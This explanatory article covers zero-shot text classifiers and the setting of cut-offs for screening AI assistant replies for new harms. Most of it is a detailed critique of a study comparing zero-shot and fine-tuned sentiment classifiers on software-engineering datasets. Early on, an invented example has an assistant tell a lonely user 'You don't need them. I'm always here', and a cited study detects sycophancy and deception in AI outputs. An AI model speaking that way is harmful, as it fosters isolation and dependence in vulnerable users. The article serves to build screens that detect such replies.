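# Zero-shot text classifiers, subjective labels and the screening of AI outputs for new kinds of harm

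## How a classifier can label text without labelled examples

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or positive and negative reviews. The usual way to build a classifier is to collect texts, pay people to label them and train a model on the result. These human labels are called gold labels, and researchers score a classifier by how well it reproduces them on texts outside its training set. This works well, but labelling is expensive, and each new category requires another round of it.

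A zero-shot text classifier assigns texts to categories using only the categories' names or descriptions in ordinary language, without labelled examples. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, trace the idea to "dataless classification", a 2008 method that placed texts and label names in a common space built from Wikipedia articles and picked the label nearest to each text. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, found that the best zero-shot classifiers could rival fine-tuned ones on developers' messages.

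Zero-shot classifiers appeal to companies that run AI assistants because they are quick to set up. A company that notices a new kind of harmful reply can usually describe it the same day, while collecting a few thousand labelled cases takes much longer. One recent example is emotional reliance, which OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) it was adding to the baseline safety tests for its future models. The concern was users who become exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

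Suppose the developer of another assistant wants to flag replies that fit the definition "the reply encourages the user to rely on the assistant for emotional support in place of other people", but has no labelled replies. A user writes that talking to the assistant is easier than talking to friends, and the assistant answers, "You don't need them. I'm always here, and I understand you better than they do." To give the classifier a choice, the developer adds a rival label, "the reply encourages the user to turn to other people". The reply and its scores in the next few paragraphs are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

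### Three ways to score a label

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its training pushes texts of similar meaning towards similar vectors. An embedding-based classifier computes a vector $t$ for the reply and a vector $l$ for each label, then takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(t,l)=\frac{t\cdot l}{\|t\|\,\|l\|}$$

Suppose the reply has the vector (2, 1, 2), the dependence label (2, 2, 1) and the rival label (2, −1, 2). Each vector has length 3, so the reply's cosine is 8/9 (0.89) with the dependence label and 7/9 (0.78) with the rival. The classifier picks the label with the highest cosine, which is dependence. Real vectors contain far more numbers, from 384 to 4,096 in the models that Aarab (2026) compared in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of zero-shot classifiers.

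This takes little compute, because the label vectors need computing only once. But the model computes each vector without access to the other text, so a high cosine may reflect little more than a shared subject. For example, a reply that gently steers a lonely user back towards friends is also about loneliness, friends and the assistant. Yin and colleagues had a related problem with the older word-vector methods of 2019. One of their test items, with the gold label "fear", describes a brother who came home very late from work. Nothing in the wording resembles "fear", so a reader has to infer it.

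Entailment-based classifiers use a model trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*, Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) explain that crowd workers create the training data by reading a premise and writing hypotheses that are clearly true in light of it, clearly false, or undecided. Yin and colleagues saw that any classification task can be put in this form. The text to classify becomes the premise, and a template such as "this text is about ..." turns each label into a hypothesis.

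The NLI model produces three raw scores, one each for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. Aarab combines them into the log-odds of entailment against the other two:

$$s=\ell_{\text{ent}}-\log\left(e^{\ell_{\text{neut}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{contra}}}\right),\qquad p_{\text{ent}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose the model scores the invented reply against the hypothesis "this reply encourages the user to rely on the assistant in place of other people" at 2, 1 and −1. Then $s$ is about 0.87 and the probability of entailment is 0.71. If the rival hypothesis gets 0.06, the classifier again chooses dependence. The model has to run once per label, which adds little work for two labels but a lot for 77.

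A generative classifier is a language model with a prompt that contains the text, the labels or definitions, and an instruction to choose among them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes twenty-five such classifiers for emotional cues in real conversations. One checks for conversations "hinting at dependence on the model for emotional validation or support" and answers yes, no or unsure. Models with extra training in applying a written policy work the same way.

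A one-word answer doesn't reveal whether the decision was close. To recover a score, Aarab gives each label a letter and looks at the raw score $v_k$ that the model assigns to each letter as its next token (the unit of text, a word or part of one, that a language model produces in one step):

$$p(y_k\mid x)=\frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

With 3 for the letter of the dependence label and 1 for its rival, dependence gets 0.88.

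Labels can also be scored written out in full, by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, found that the shortcut of replacing full labels with single tokens, such as letters, lowered accuracy by three to six points on average. They mainly compared token probabilities, on eleven open models, with two methods that need no access to the model's internals: asking the model to state its confidence, and running it ten times to see how often it gives the same answer. They measured performance by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77, and the other two methods reached 0.57 to 0.66. Confidence stated on a verbal scale from "not at all" to "completely" confident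 matched the actual rate of right answers best on average, but it was a poor guide to which answers were right.

Rerankers, a fourth family, come from search engines, where they take a query and a document together and score the document's relevance. Aarab classifies with a reranker by treating the text as the query and each label sentence as a document.

### From choosing a label to raising a flag

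The invented reply was easy to classify because the two labels were well separated. A reply about sorting a list in Python has nothing to do with either label, but the same classifiers would still assign it whichever label scored higher.

A screen, meaning a classifier that runs over an assistant's outputs to flag possible cases of a harm, has only one category and the absence of that category, and the absence has very little content for a text to match. Adding the label "the reply does not encourage dependence" is unlikely to help an embedding-based classifier, since that sentence shares almost all its words with its opposite. The practical solution is to score the harm label alone and flag every reply whose score reaches a cut-off.

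The position of the cut-off decides which errors the screen makes. Take 1,000 replies, again invented, of which people have judged 20 to encourage dependence:

| | Gold label: dependence | Gold label: no dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 15/40 or 0.375. Recall is the share of true cases that the screen flags, 15/20 or 0.75. A lower cut-off would flag more replies, which can only raise recall and usually costs precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

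$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=0.50$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The "no dependence" class has an F1 of 0.98, so macro-F1 here is 0.74. Researchers prefer macro-F1 to plain accuracy when one class is rare. This screen is 97% accurate. A screen that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be below 0.50.

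Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.97, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two labellers flagged 4% and 2% of replies at random, 0.942. Kappa is therefore 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is much less impressive than 97% agreement. The two labellers may be a classifier and a person, or two people.

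In practice, rarity makes a larger share of flags wrong than the table shows. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages indicate heightened emotional attachment. If dependence-encouraging replies were that rare, a million replies would contain 300 of them. The same screen would catch 225 and raise about 25,500 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

### Where to put the cut-off

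Cosine similarity has no natural threshold. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six embedding models over the same 1,379 sentence pairs and accepted pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8. One model accepted 17.5% of the pairs and another 84.5%, while human raters put 24.5% at or above 0.8 on the equivalent scale. All six models ranked the pairs about equally well, so the problem was the scale of their scores, and a curve fitted for each model corrected most of it. Fitting each curve required several thousand pairs that people had already rated.

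When a classifier outputs probabilities, many researchers set the cut-off at 0.5, because that ought to mean "more likely than not". *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), which tested a commercial zero-shot model called Jev on tasks from published papers, fixed 0.5 in advance for yes/no questions and fitted a cut-off on labelled data only where the original paper had done so. A cut-off of 0.5 is also common for safety classifiers, but it may not be the best choice. On *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark of harmful content in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, two widely used safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, reached their best F1 at a cut-off of around 0.1.

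The most direct evidence on AI outputs comes from Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*. They used Jev to detect failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and privacy violations on 44 benchmarks. With a single generic yes/no question, Jev ranked failures above harmless outputs well, with a median AUROC of 0.886. The unadjusted probabilities were less useful, with a median F1 of 0.706 at a cut-off of 0.5. Fitting the cut-off on ten labelled items raised the median to 0.793. A correction that needs no labels, which estimates the share of positives from the scores and shifts the probabilities to match, lowered F1 to between 0.571 and 0.690.

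The gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had checked against human judgement. On the validated benchmarks, a cut-off of 0.5 did as well as a fitted one, and fitting on ten labels lowered performance by 0.025. So a developer can't count on ten labels to improve a screen, but without labels they can't find out whether 0.5 is a good choice for the harm in question.

Even a small labelled sample is hard to get when the harm is rare. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) advises labelling at least 200 utterances by hand before setting a cut-off for emotion recognition on new data, and more when some classes are rare. At OpenAI's rate of 0.03%, a random sample of 200 messages would contain an average of 0.06 cases of emotional attachment, so it would very likely contain none. The developer would then have to search for positive cases with the same classifier that needs the cut-off.

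Harmless replies, on the other hand, are plentiful, and they settle half the problem. Suppose the developer takes $m$ harmless replies and sets the cut-off so that no more than a share $q$ of them score above it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rate of false alarms on new harmless replies of the same kind is then at most

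$$q+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 replies, $q$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 5%, the bound is about 2.4%. It guarantees a limit on how much work the reviewers will face, but not on the share of harmful replies that the classifier misses.

*Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (2025) points out that a generative classifier that returns only a label has no cut-off for the developer to adjust. It proposes having the model compare texts in pairs and building a ranking from the results. Reading token probabilities doesn't always solve this problem. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a safety classifier that reasons before it answers put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of harmless items, the classifier kept about a tenth of its recall.

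### What "no labelled data" can mean

Papers use "zero-shot" for three situations, and the developer could be in any of them. Labelled examples of dependence may exist for another company's chatbot but not for this assistant. There may be no labelled examples of dependence anywhere, but many of related categories such as sycophancy or manipulation. Or there may be none for any related category either, so the classifier can rely only on its general training.

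Yin and colleagues drew part of this distinction in 2019. In their "label-partially-unseen" tests, the model was trained on some of a task's labels and tested on the rest. In the "label-fully-unseen" tests, it got no task-specific training. One task was to recognise needs such as shelter or water in reports from emergencies. An entailment model trained on MNLI, an NLI dataset, scored 15 out of 100 without training on any of the task's labels, and 48 to 53 on unseen labels after training on the others. A second model, trained on different NLI data, gained less, rising from 37 to between 45 and 52. In the emotion task, training on some labels hardly helped the MNLI model with the rest. Training on related labels can therefore help a lot, but how much depends on the task and the model.

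Some "zero-shot" results are less relevant to a new harm than they appear, because the classifier has already been trained on similar labelled examples. Laurer and colleagues trained a popular entailment-based classifier on five NLI datasets and 28 ordinary classification datasets, with up to 500 examples per class, and toxicity was among the subjects. Running that model on abusive comments from a new forum would test it on a new source of text but a familiar category. To test generalisation, they also trained 28 models that each left out one dataset, and these beat a model trained only on NLI data by 9.4% on average. But leaving out one dataset of reviews still leaves other reviews in the training data, so this is a better test of generalisation to new sources than to new categories.

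Aarab drew the 22 test datasets of the BTZSC benchmark from the pool that Laurer and colleagues had compiled, and tried to avoid models whose documentation lists those datasets as labelled training data. In this benchmark, "zero-shot" means that no labelled examples from its tasks were used for training or model selection. Aarab concedes that the models' undocumented pretraining text may still include the public test data. It is close to impossible to verify that a large language model was trained on no labels for any related category.

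Labels from another source aren't enough to set the cut-off either. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier that decides a case when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a reviewer. The researchers used development data to choose a confidence level at which the classifier should decide 80% of cases itself. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version without calibration training decided only 34% to 42%. Calibration training raised this to 73% to 78%, but it used labelled safety data.

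### When the gold label is the problem

All of these scores treat the gold label as correct. A classifier can disagree with that label because the classifier is wrong, but also for two other reasons, which require different responses.

Rater disagreement occurs when people given the same instructions label the same item differently. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether model responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, the experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, including some agreement by chance. A classifier that always matched one expert on such judgements would disagree with another on about a quarter of them. Classifiers would be more helpful if they gave contested items middling scores, so that a developer could send those items to people. But in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, which has a separate class for sensitive, ambiguous items, the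 three models studied tended to score those items as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

An annotation convention is a rule that annotators follow consistently but that the label wording does not state. Guo and colleagues found one in a sycophancy benchmark where a scoring program assigned the labels. The label was supposed to mark answers that shift towards the user's stated belief, but it tracked whether the answer was correct. Jev applied the label as worded, so its AUROC on the official labels was 0.540, barely above chance. It rose to 0.941 when the researchers added the true answer to the input. When they relabelled the items by whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, adding the true answer lowered AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288, worse than chance.

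If a classifier makes errors because it hasn't been told a labelling convention, a sentence or a few examples in the prompt can fix them, because the convention is a consistent rule it can pick up. This won't fix errors that come from disagreement among raters, since no single set of answers would satisfy them all. A developer can't distinguish the two causes from a list of errors, but can do so by having several people label the same replies independently. If the raters disagree with one another, the definition covers cases on which people differ. If they agree and the classifier keeps missing the same kind of reply, they may well be applying an unwritten rule.

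## A controlled experiment on sentiment in software engineering

Sentiment analysis sorts texts by whether they express a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Researchers who study software development use it on developers' comments, for example to see how emotions relate to the time it takes to fix a bug. General-purpose tools do badly on these comments, partly because developers use ordinary words in technical senses, as when they "kill" a process. Tools trained on data from one platform also lose accuracy on another, so researchers must keep labelling new data. Alfayez and Binkhonain wanted to know whether zero-shot classifiers could make this labelling unnecessary.

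Their study comes close to a controlled experiment. They ran the same texts through 18 models with seven wordings of the labels, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the wording from that of the model. They then compared the best combinations with fine-tuned classifiers and read through the errors the zero-shot classifiers shared. Sentiment is an easier case than emotional dependence in one important respect, because plenty of labelled sentiment data already exists.

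### Eighteen models on seven datasets

The seven datasets are public and contain 19,135 texts. The largest has 7,122 comments on code changes from GitHub, and the smallest has 201 chat messages from Gitter. The others are posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers; sentences about programming interfaces from the same site (the "API reviews"); code review comments from Gerrit; app reviews from Google Play; and sentences from the issue tracker Jira. Four datasets have positive, negative and neutral classes. Gitter and Jira have no neutral class in this study, and Gerrit has only negative and non-negative classes.

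The people who labelled these texts used quite different methods. *Can We Use SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting?* (Novielli, Calefato and colleagues, 2020) explains that trained raters first looked for an emotion in each GitHub comment. They labelled the comment positive if it showed love or joy, negative if it showed anger, sadness or fear, and neutral if it showed no emotion. The three researchers who labelled the Gerrit comments had no guidelines and went by how they would feel if they received each comment. They agreed fully on only 62.5% of comments, with a kappa of 0.41, according to *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research* (Novielli, Girardi and Lanubile, 2018).

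Alfayez and Binkhonain tested eighteen models: twelve embedding models, four entailment models, one generative model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and TARS (task-aware representation of sentences). TARS takes the text and one label at a time as input and outputs true or false. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo in May 2024 for its efficiency and cost, so its scores are a poor guide to current language models.

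With the datasets' original one-word labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first, with the highest macro-F1 on four of the seven datasets (0.75 on Gerrit, 0.73 on GitHub, 0.72 on Stack Overflow and 0.52 on API reviews). Three entailment models and one embedding model, Twitter-RoBERTa, tied for second. Most of the other embedding models did much worse. On Stack Overflow, the twelve embedding models scored between 0.14 and 0.67. The comparison is a little unfair to embedding-based classification, because five of the twelve, including BERT and ALBERT, were general language models trained to predict words in running text, without extra training in matching texts of similar meaning.

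### Seven wordings of the same labels

The original labels were single words such as "positive". Alfayez and Binkhonain wrote four alternatives themselves and used ChatGPT to produce the words for two more.

They call their own four wordings "expert-curated", which may overstate the process. The two authors each drafted phrases from their own understanding of the classes, then met to agree on a final version. They had disagreed about whether to write "with" or "has", and about whether to mention the emotions behind each class. The final phrases were short, such as "An app review with positive sentiment", with the type of text changed to suit each dataset. The neutral label was a negation of the other two. These labels are carefully phrased names that have little in common with a written policy, since none of them specified how to classify a polite "thanks" or a calmly worded bug report.

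For the generated wordings, they asked ChatGPT for words that best describe positive sentiment and put all 26 into the label, including "cheerfulness", "happiness" and "optimism". The table gives macro-F1 on the full GitHub dataset for one model of each type, using the app-review version of each wording.

| Label for the positive class | Twitter-RoBERTa (embedding) | DeBERTa-v3-large (entailment) | TARS | GPT-3.5 Turbo (generative) |
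|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| "A positive app review" | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "An app review with positive sentiment" | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| "An app review with positive, joy, or love sentiments" | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| "An app review with" 26 generated words | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Wording clearly matters. A phrase that anyone could write in a minute raised Twitter-RoBERTa's score on GitHub by 16 points. The long word lists lowered scores sharply, and on Stack Overflow they cut DeBERTa, the best entailment model, from 0.80 to 0.24. A likely reason is that entailment models treat the hypothesis fairly literally, and few developers' comments express bliss, jolliness and euphoria at once. The neutral label was even stranger, since it denied both the positive list and the negative one.

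The best wording for one model could be a bad one for another. "With positive sentiment" was the best choice for Twitter-RoBERTa on most datasets, but it lowered TARS's score on Stack Overflow from 0.62 to 0.36, and that of OpenAI's largest embedding model on the API reviews from 0.36 to 0.08. *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2023) had reported the same instability in three open language models. One of them, WizardLM, scored between 0.41 and 0.59 on a set of Stack Overflow sentences, depending on which of three similar prompts it was given.

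GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on GitHub when the label named emotions. Its score rose from 0.73 to 0.82 with the wording in the table, and to 0.83 with a version that dropped "positive" and mentioned only joy or love. The GitHub raters had these emotions in their guidelines, but repeating what the raters looked for does not always raise the score. The Stack Overflow raters used the same list of emotions, and there the emotions-only wording lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 0.72 to 0.62.

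### How close zero-shot came to fine-tuning

To compare zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers, Alfayez and Binkhonain split each dataset into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet on the training portions. They compared these with nine zero-shot combinations of model and wording, including the most successful ones from the earlier rounds and the best model of each type with the original labels.

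A statistical test then sorted all the classifiers into ranks by macro-F1. Twitter-RoBERTa with "positive sentiment" landed in the top rank next to fine-tuned BERT and fine-tuned ALBERT, ahead of the other three fine-tuned models. This is the basis for the claim that zero-shot classifiers can match fine-tuned ones. The scores for each dataset look rather different:

| Dataset | Test items | Twitter-RoBERTa, "positive sentiment" | Five fine-tuned models |
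|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 713 | 0.79 | 0.92–0.94 |
| API reviews | 452 | 0.58 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Stack Overflow | 443 | 0.81 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Gerrit | 160 | 0.79 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Jira | 93 | 0.96 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Google Play | 35 | 0.60 | 0.43–0.58 |
| Gitter | 21 | 0.95 | 0.38–0.84 |

On the three largest test sets, every fine-tuned model beat the best zero-shot classifier, and the gap was wide on GitHub and the API reviews. Results were roughly tied on Gerrit and Jira. The zero-shot classifier won only on Google Play and Gitter, which have 35 and 21 test items.

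Twitter-RoBERTa and fine-tuned BERT both average 0.78 over all seven datasets. Without the two small sets, Google Play and Gitter, Twitter-RoBERTa averages 0.79 and BERT averages 0.87. The tie therefore depends on those two sets, which contain 56 of the 1,917 test items.

The fine-tuned models failed on Gitter because they had only about 160 messages to learn from. Two of them scored 0.38, the same as a classifier that labels every message positive. In 2020, Novielli and colleagues found that an older trainable classifier needed about 1,200 labelled texts to come near its best performance on GitHub and Stack Overflow. Someone with only 160 labelled texts may well be better off with a zero-shot classifier, which is a useful result but a much narrower one than parity.

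Google Play is an even less reliable basis for comparison. Only 25 of its 341 reviews are neutral, so a test set of 35 has two or three of them, yet the neutral class counts for a third of the macro-F1 score. Zhang et al. reached 0.98 on this dataset with a 2023 language model, zero-shot, and 1.00 when they added five labelled examples. The best zero-shot score in Alfayez and Binkhonain's comparison was 0.61. Both studies tested on 35 reviews, so the gap is probably due as much to a handful of reviews as to the models.

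On GitHub, where there is plenty of data, the two studies agree. Zhang et al. got 0.94 from fine-tuned RoBERTa and 0.72 from their best prompted language models. The way Novielli and colleagues built the GitHub dataset may favour trained models somewhat. They first labelled a random sample, which gave them 3,931 comments. They then trained a classifier on those labels, used it to find more positive and negative comments, and kept only those that raters gave the same label without seeing the classifier's answer. As a result, a trained classifier had already got about 45% of the final dataset right. This can't fully explain the gap, since fine-tuning also won clearly on the API reviews and Stack Overflow.

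### What the winner already knew

Twitter-RoBERTa counts as a zero-shot classifier here because it had no training on developers' comments. But its makers had fine-tuned it on tweets that people had labelled as positive, negative or neutral, the same classes as in the new task. Only the type of text was different. For the developer screening a chatbot for dependence, the equivalent would be having thousands of labelled examples from another company's chatbot.

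The same holds for the second-best embedding model, a version of RoBERTa trained to recognise emotions. Every embedding combination in the top two ranks used one of these two models. OpenAI's three embedding models, which were not trained specifically on sentiment, scored at most 0.64 on GitHub and 0.65 on Stack Overflow with any wording. These lower scores are more relevant to embedding-based classifiers when the harm is one that nobody has labelled.

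DeBERTa's results are more encouraging because its extra training was in entailment, not sentiment. With suitable wordings, it reached 0.74 on the full GitHub dataset and 0.80 on the full Stack Overflow dataset. However, the same model with the same wording scored only 0.65 on the tenth of the Stack Overflow data used for testing, and the paper doesn't explain the drop.

Alfayez and Binkhonain used the gold labels to find the best combinations of 18 models and seven wordings, 126 in all. They used the full datasets for this, including the texts that later served as the test set. This probably inflated the winner's score only slightly, since Twitter-RoBERTa did well with several wordings. The bigger problem is that nobody could have made the choice without labelled data. A developer who wants to flag replies that encourage dependence can think of seven ways to phrase the label, but if they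 pick "positive" where "positive sentiment" would have been better, they may lose 16 points without knowing it.

The comparison also left out SentiStrength-SE, a simpler tool from 2017 that adds up sentiment scores from a word list adjusted by hand for software text. In 2020, Novielli and colleagues ran it on GitHub comments without retraining and got a macro-F1 of 0.80. Twitter-RoBERTa with its best wording got 0.76 on the full dataset and 0.79 on the tenth used for testing. Alfayez and Binkhonain excluded such tools because earlier work had found that fine-tuned models beat them. That is a good reason to exclude them when looking for the highest score, but they would have been an informative baseline for classifiers that use no labels from the platform. SentiStrength-SE also relied on some labelled data, since its developers tuned it on Jira comments.

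### The errors that all zero-shot classifiers shared

Alfayez and Binkhonain next looked at why the zero-shot classifiers failed. They collected the 68 test items that all nine zero-shot combinations had got wrong, and each author sorted them by cause. They took their categories from the 2018 benchmark by Novielli and colleagues, who had developed them by reading texts that three sentiment tools had all misclassified.

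The largest category was subjectivity in annotation, with 41 items (60.29%). Another 15 were "polar facts", events that most people would welcome or regret, reported in a neutral tone, such as "this doesn't work". Polite phrases such as "Thanks!" accounted for six items, figurative language for three, and pragmatics, such as reports of other people's opinions, for another three. Of the 19 items that all five fine-tuned models had also missed, 14 were attributed to subjectivity, three to politeness, and one each to polar facts and figurative language.

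The two authors agreed on the categories with a kappa of 0.71, which is decent for this kind of work. But this measures their agreement about why a classifier had failed. The study has no data on whether the original raters had disagreed about the text of the 68 items.

Zhang et al., who used the same scheme, put an item in the "subjectivity" category when their own reading differed from the gold label. One of their examples is "Less likely to be blocked by paranoid firewall configurations". The gold label was negative, but they thought the sentence was positive because being blocked less often is good. This shows that two readers in 2023 disagreed with the label, but not whether developers in general would split over the sentence, whether the original raters made a mistake, or whether they followed a convention that nobody had written into the label.

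It is also odd that none of the 68 items ended up under "general error", the category for a classifier missing a cue that people would notice. Zhang et al. found eight such cases, one of them with an unhappy emoticon, among 46 items that three language models had missed both with and without examples. Perhaps nine zero-shot combinations never all miss the same obvious cue, but the authors may also have been generous to the models when categorizing the errors. Their example of figurative language is the sentence "So initializing high is better than too low", with the gold label negative. It is hard to find any irony in it, and the label looks doubtful.

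Of the 15 polar facts that every zero-shot classifier missed, 14 were labelled correctly by at least one fine-tuned model, compared with 27 of the 41 subjective items. The result for polar facts is what one would expect if raters labelled them consistently and the fine-tuned models learned the pattern. The result for subjective items is only weak evidence that their labels were predictable, because with five models and two or three classes, some labels will be correct by chance.

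### A recount of all the errors

The 68 shared errors are a small fraction of all the errors. Alfayez and Binkhonain report error counts only by dataset, and the totals in this table are sums of those counts.

| Dataset | Test items | Errors by Twitter-RoBERTa, "positive sentiment" | Errors by fine-tuned BERT | Missed by all nine zero-shot combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 713 | 154 | 54 | 19 |
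| API reviews | 452 | 149 | 51 | 35 |
| Stack Overflow | 443 | 86 | 47 | 10 |
| Gerrit | 160 | 23 | 24 | 0 |
| Jira | 93 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Google Play | 35 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Gitter | 21 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 1,917 | 421 | 193 | 68 |

The best zero-shot classifier made 421 errors, or 22% of the test items. The authors attributed 41 of these, about 10%, to subjectivity. Their conclusion that subjectivity and polar facts are the main causes of zero-shot misclassification holds for the 68 errors they categorised, but they did not categorise the other 353. Some of those may be subjective as well. The shared list includes only items that all nine combinations got wrong, and with three classes, one combination could easily produce the gold label for a contested item by luck.

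The comparison with BERT gives a better idea of how many errors disagreement could explain. BERT, which was trained on a few thousand labels from the same raters, made 193 errors on the same items, 228 fewer than the zero-shot classifier. If raters had split over a text more or less at random, so that the gold label depended on who happened to be working that day, training on other texts wouldn't help BERT predict that label. Disagreement of this kind limits how well any classifier can score, so it can't explain the errors that training removed, which are more than half of the zero-shot classifier's total. BERT made 237 fewer errors on GitHub, the API reviews and Stack Overflow, and nine more on the other four datasets together.

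The GitHub labels support the same conclusion. Two trained raters independently labelled the first 4,000 comments and disagreed on 340 (8.5%), with a kappa of 0.84. They discussed these cases and dropped the 42 they couldn't settle. Twitter-RoBERTa, the zero-shot classifier, disagreed with the final labels on 21.6% of the GitHub test items, and BERT on 7.6%. Twitter-RoBERTa's error rate was therefore more than twice the raters' initial disagreement rate, even though the most contested comments had been removed.

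A handful of examples doesn't give the same benefit as fine-tuning. Zhang et al. put one, three or five randomly chosen labelled examples in the prompt, and the gains over zero-shot were not statistically significant. On GitHub the best score stayed at 0.72. Jira was an exception, mainly because the models had often answered "neutral" in a task without that class, and the examples reduced this error.

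Some of the counts in Alfayez and Binkhonain's paper are inconsistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo with the original labels was right on 73% of all GitHub comments, but on only 54% of the 713 in the test set, a tenth of the total. Chance should shift the figure by only two or three points. On Gitter, the same combination has a macro-F1 of 0.66 in one place and no errors in another. The figures for Twitter-RoBERTa and BERT are consistent with one another, so the totals of 421 and 193 look sound. The list of 68 is less certain. An item was listed only if every combination missed it, so a faulty run with too many errors would have made the list longer.

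### Why shared errors attract odd labels

Looking at the errors that all classifiers share can turn up hard cases, but it also picks out texts whose gold labels are strange. Suppose that most readers would call a comment positive but its gold label is negative. Any competent classifier will label it positive and be marked wrong. When the gold label is sensible, at least one classifier will often get the comment right, because the classifiers have different weaknesses.

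A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let $o$ be the share of items with an odd label, $a$ the chance that a classifier misses such an item, and $b$ the chance that it misses an ordinary one. If $k$ classifiers make their errors independently, the share of odd labels among the items that all of them miss is

$$\frac{o\,a^k}{o\,a^k+(1-o)\,b^k}$$

With invented values of 2% for $o$, 0.9 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, 8% of a single classifier's errors involve an odd label. The proportion rises to 65% for errors that three classifiers share and to over 99.9% for errors that nine share. Real classifiers aren't independent, and the nine combinations included three that used Twitter-RoBERTa and two that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they may be worth only three or four independent ones. Even so, odd labels would account for most of the shared errors, though they cause few of the errors overall.

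Earlier error analyses fit this pattern. In 2020, Novielli and colleagues randomly sampled 320 texts that two classifiers, both trained on a different platform, had misclassified. They attributed 214 (about two thirds) to general errors and 35 (11%) to subjectivity. Zhang et al. looked at texts that three language models had all misclassified under two conditions, and the share attributed to subjectivity was 28%. For texts misclassified by nine zero-shot combinations, it was 60%. Stricter selection explains only part of this rise, because the classifiers also improved over these years and different people sorted the errors on different datasets. Better classifiers have a similar effect, though, since they lower $b$ and odd labels then make up more of the remaining errors.

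The selection can also miss known disagreement. The Gerrit raters agreed fully on fewer than two thirds of the comments before the positive and neutral classes were merged, yet none of the 68 items on the list come from Gerrit. One of the nine combinations, Twitter-RoBERTa with the one-word labels, labelled every Gerrit test comment non-negative. It was therefore right about all the non-negative comments, which kept them off the list. Each of the 40 negative comments was labelled correctly by at least one other combination. All five fine-tuned models, however, missed the same 11 Gerrit comments.

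The errors of the fine-tuned models would generally have been a better place to look for disagreement. These models had been trained on examples of how the raters usually decided, yet all five misclassified the same 84 items. Alfayez and Binkhonain categorised only the 19 that the zero-shot classifiers had also missed.

### What several annotators per item would have added

Most of the datasets in this study have a single gold label for each item, chosen by vote or discussion. For example, three trained coders labelled each Stack Overflow post and the majority decided the label, so a post with a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

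Overall agreement figures show where disagreement is common, but not whether it explains an error on a particular text. In *A Gold Standard for Emotion Annotation in Stack Overflow* (2018), coders agreed between 86% and 98% of the time, depending on the emotion. Agreement was this high partly because most posts don't express any given emotion, so both coders usually say "no". Disagreement also remains when raters follow guidelines. In *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* (2020), two raters followed published guidelines and still agreed less on long Stack Overflow questions than on short GitHub comments. They thought this might be because a long text often contains both praise and complaint.

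In *On the Subjectivity of Emotions in Software Projects*, Herrmann, Obaidi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 94 people with a background in computing, most of them students, about the same set of 96 statements. Half the statements came from the GitHub dataset and half from a set of Stack Overflow sentences. Participants labelled them positive, neutral or negative without guidelines. The median answer matched the gold label for 60 of the 96 statements (62.5%). For the GitHub statements, it matched 33 of 48 but was the opposite of the gold label in seven cases.

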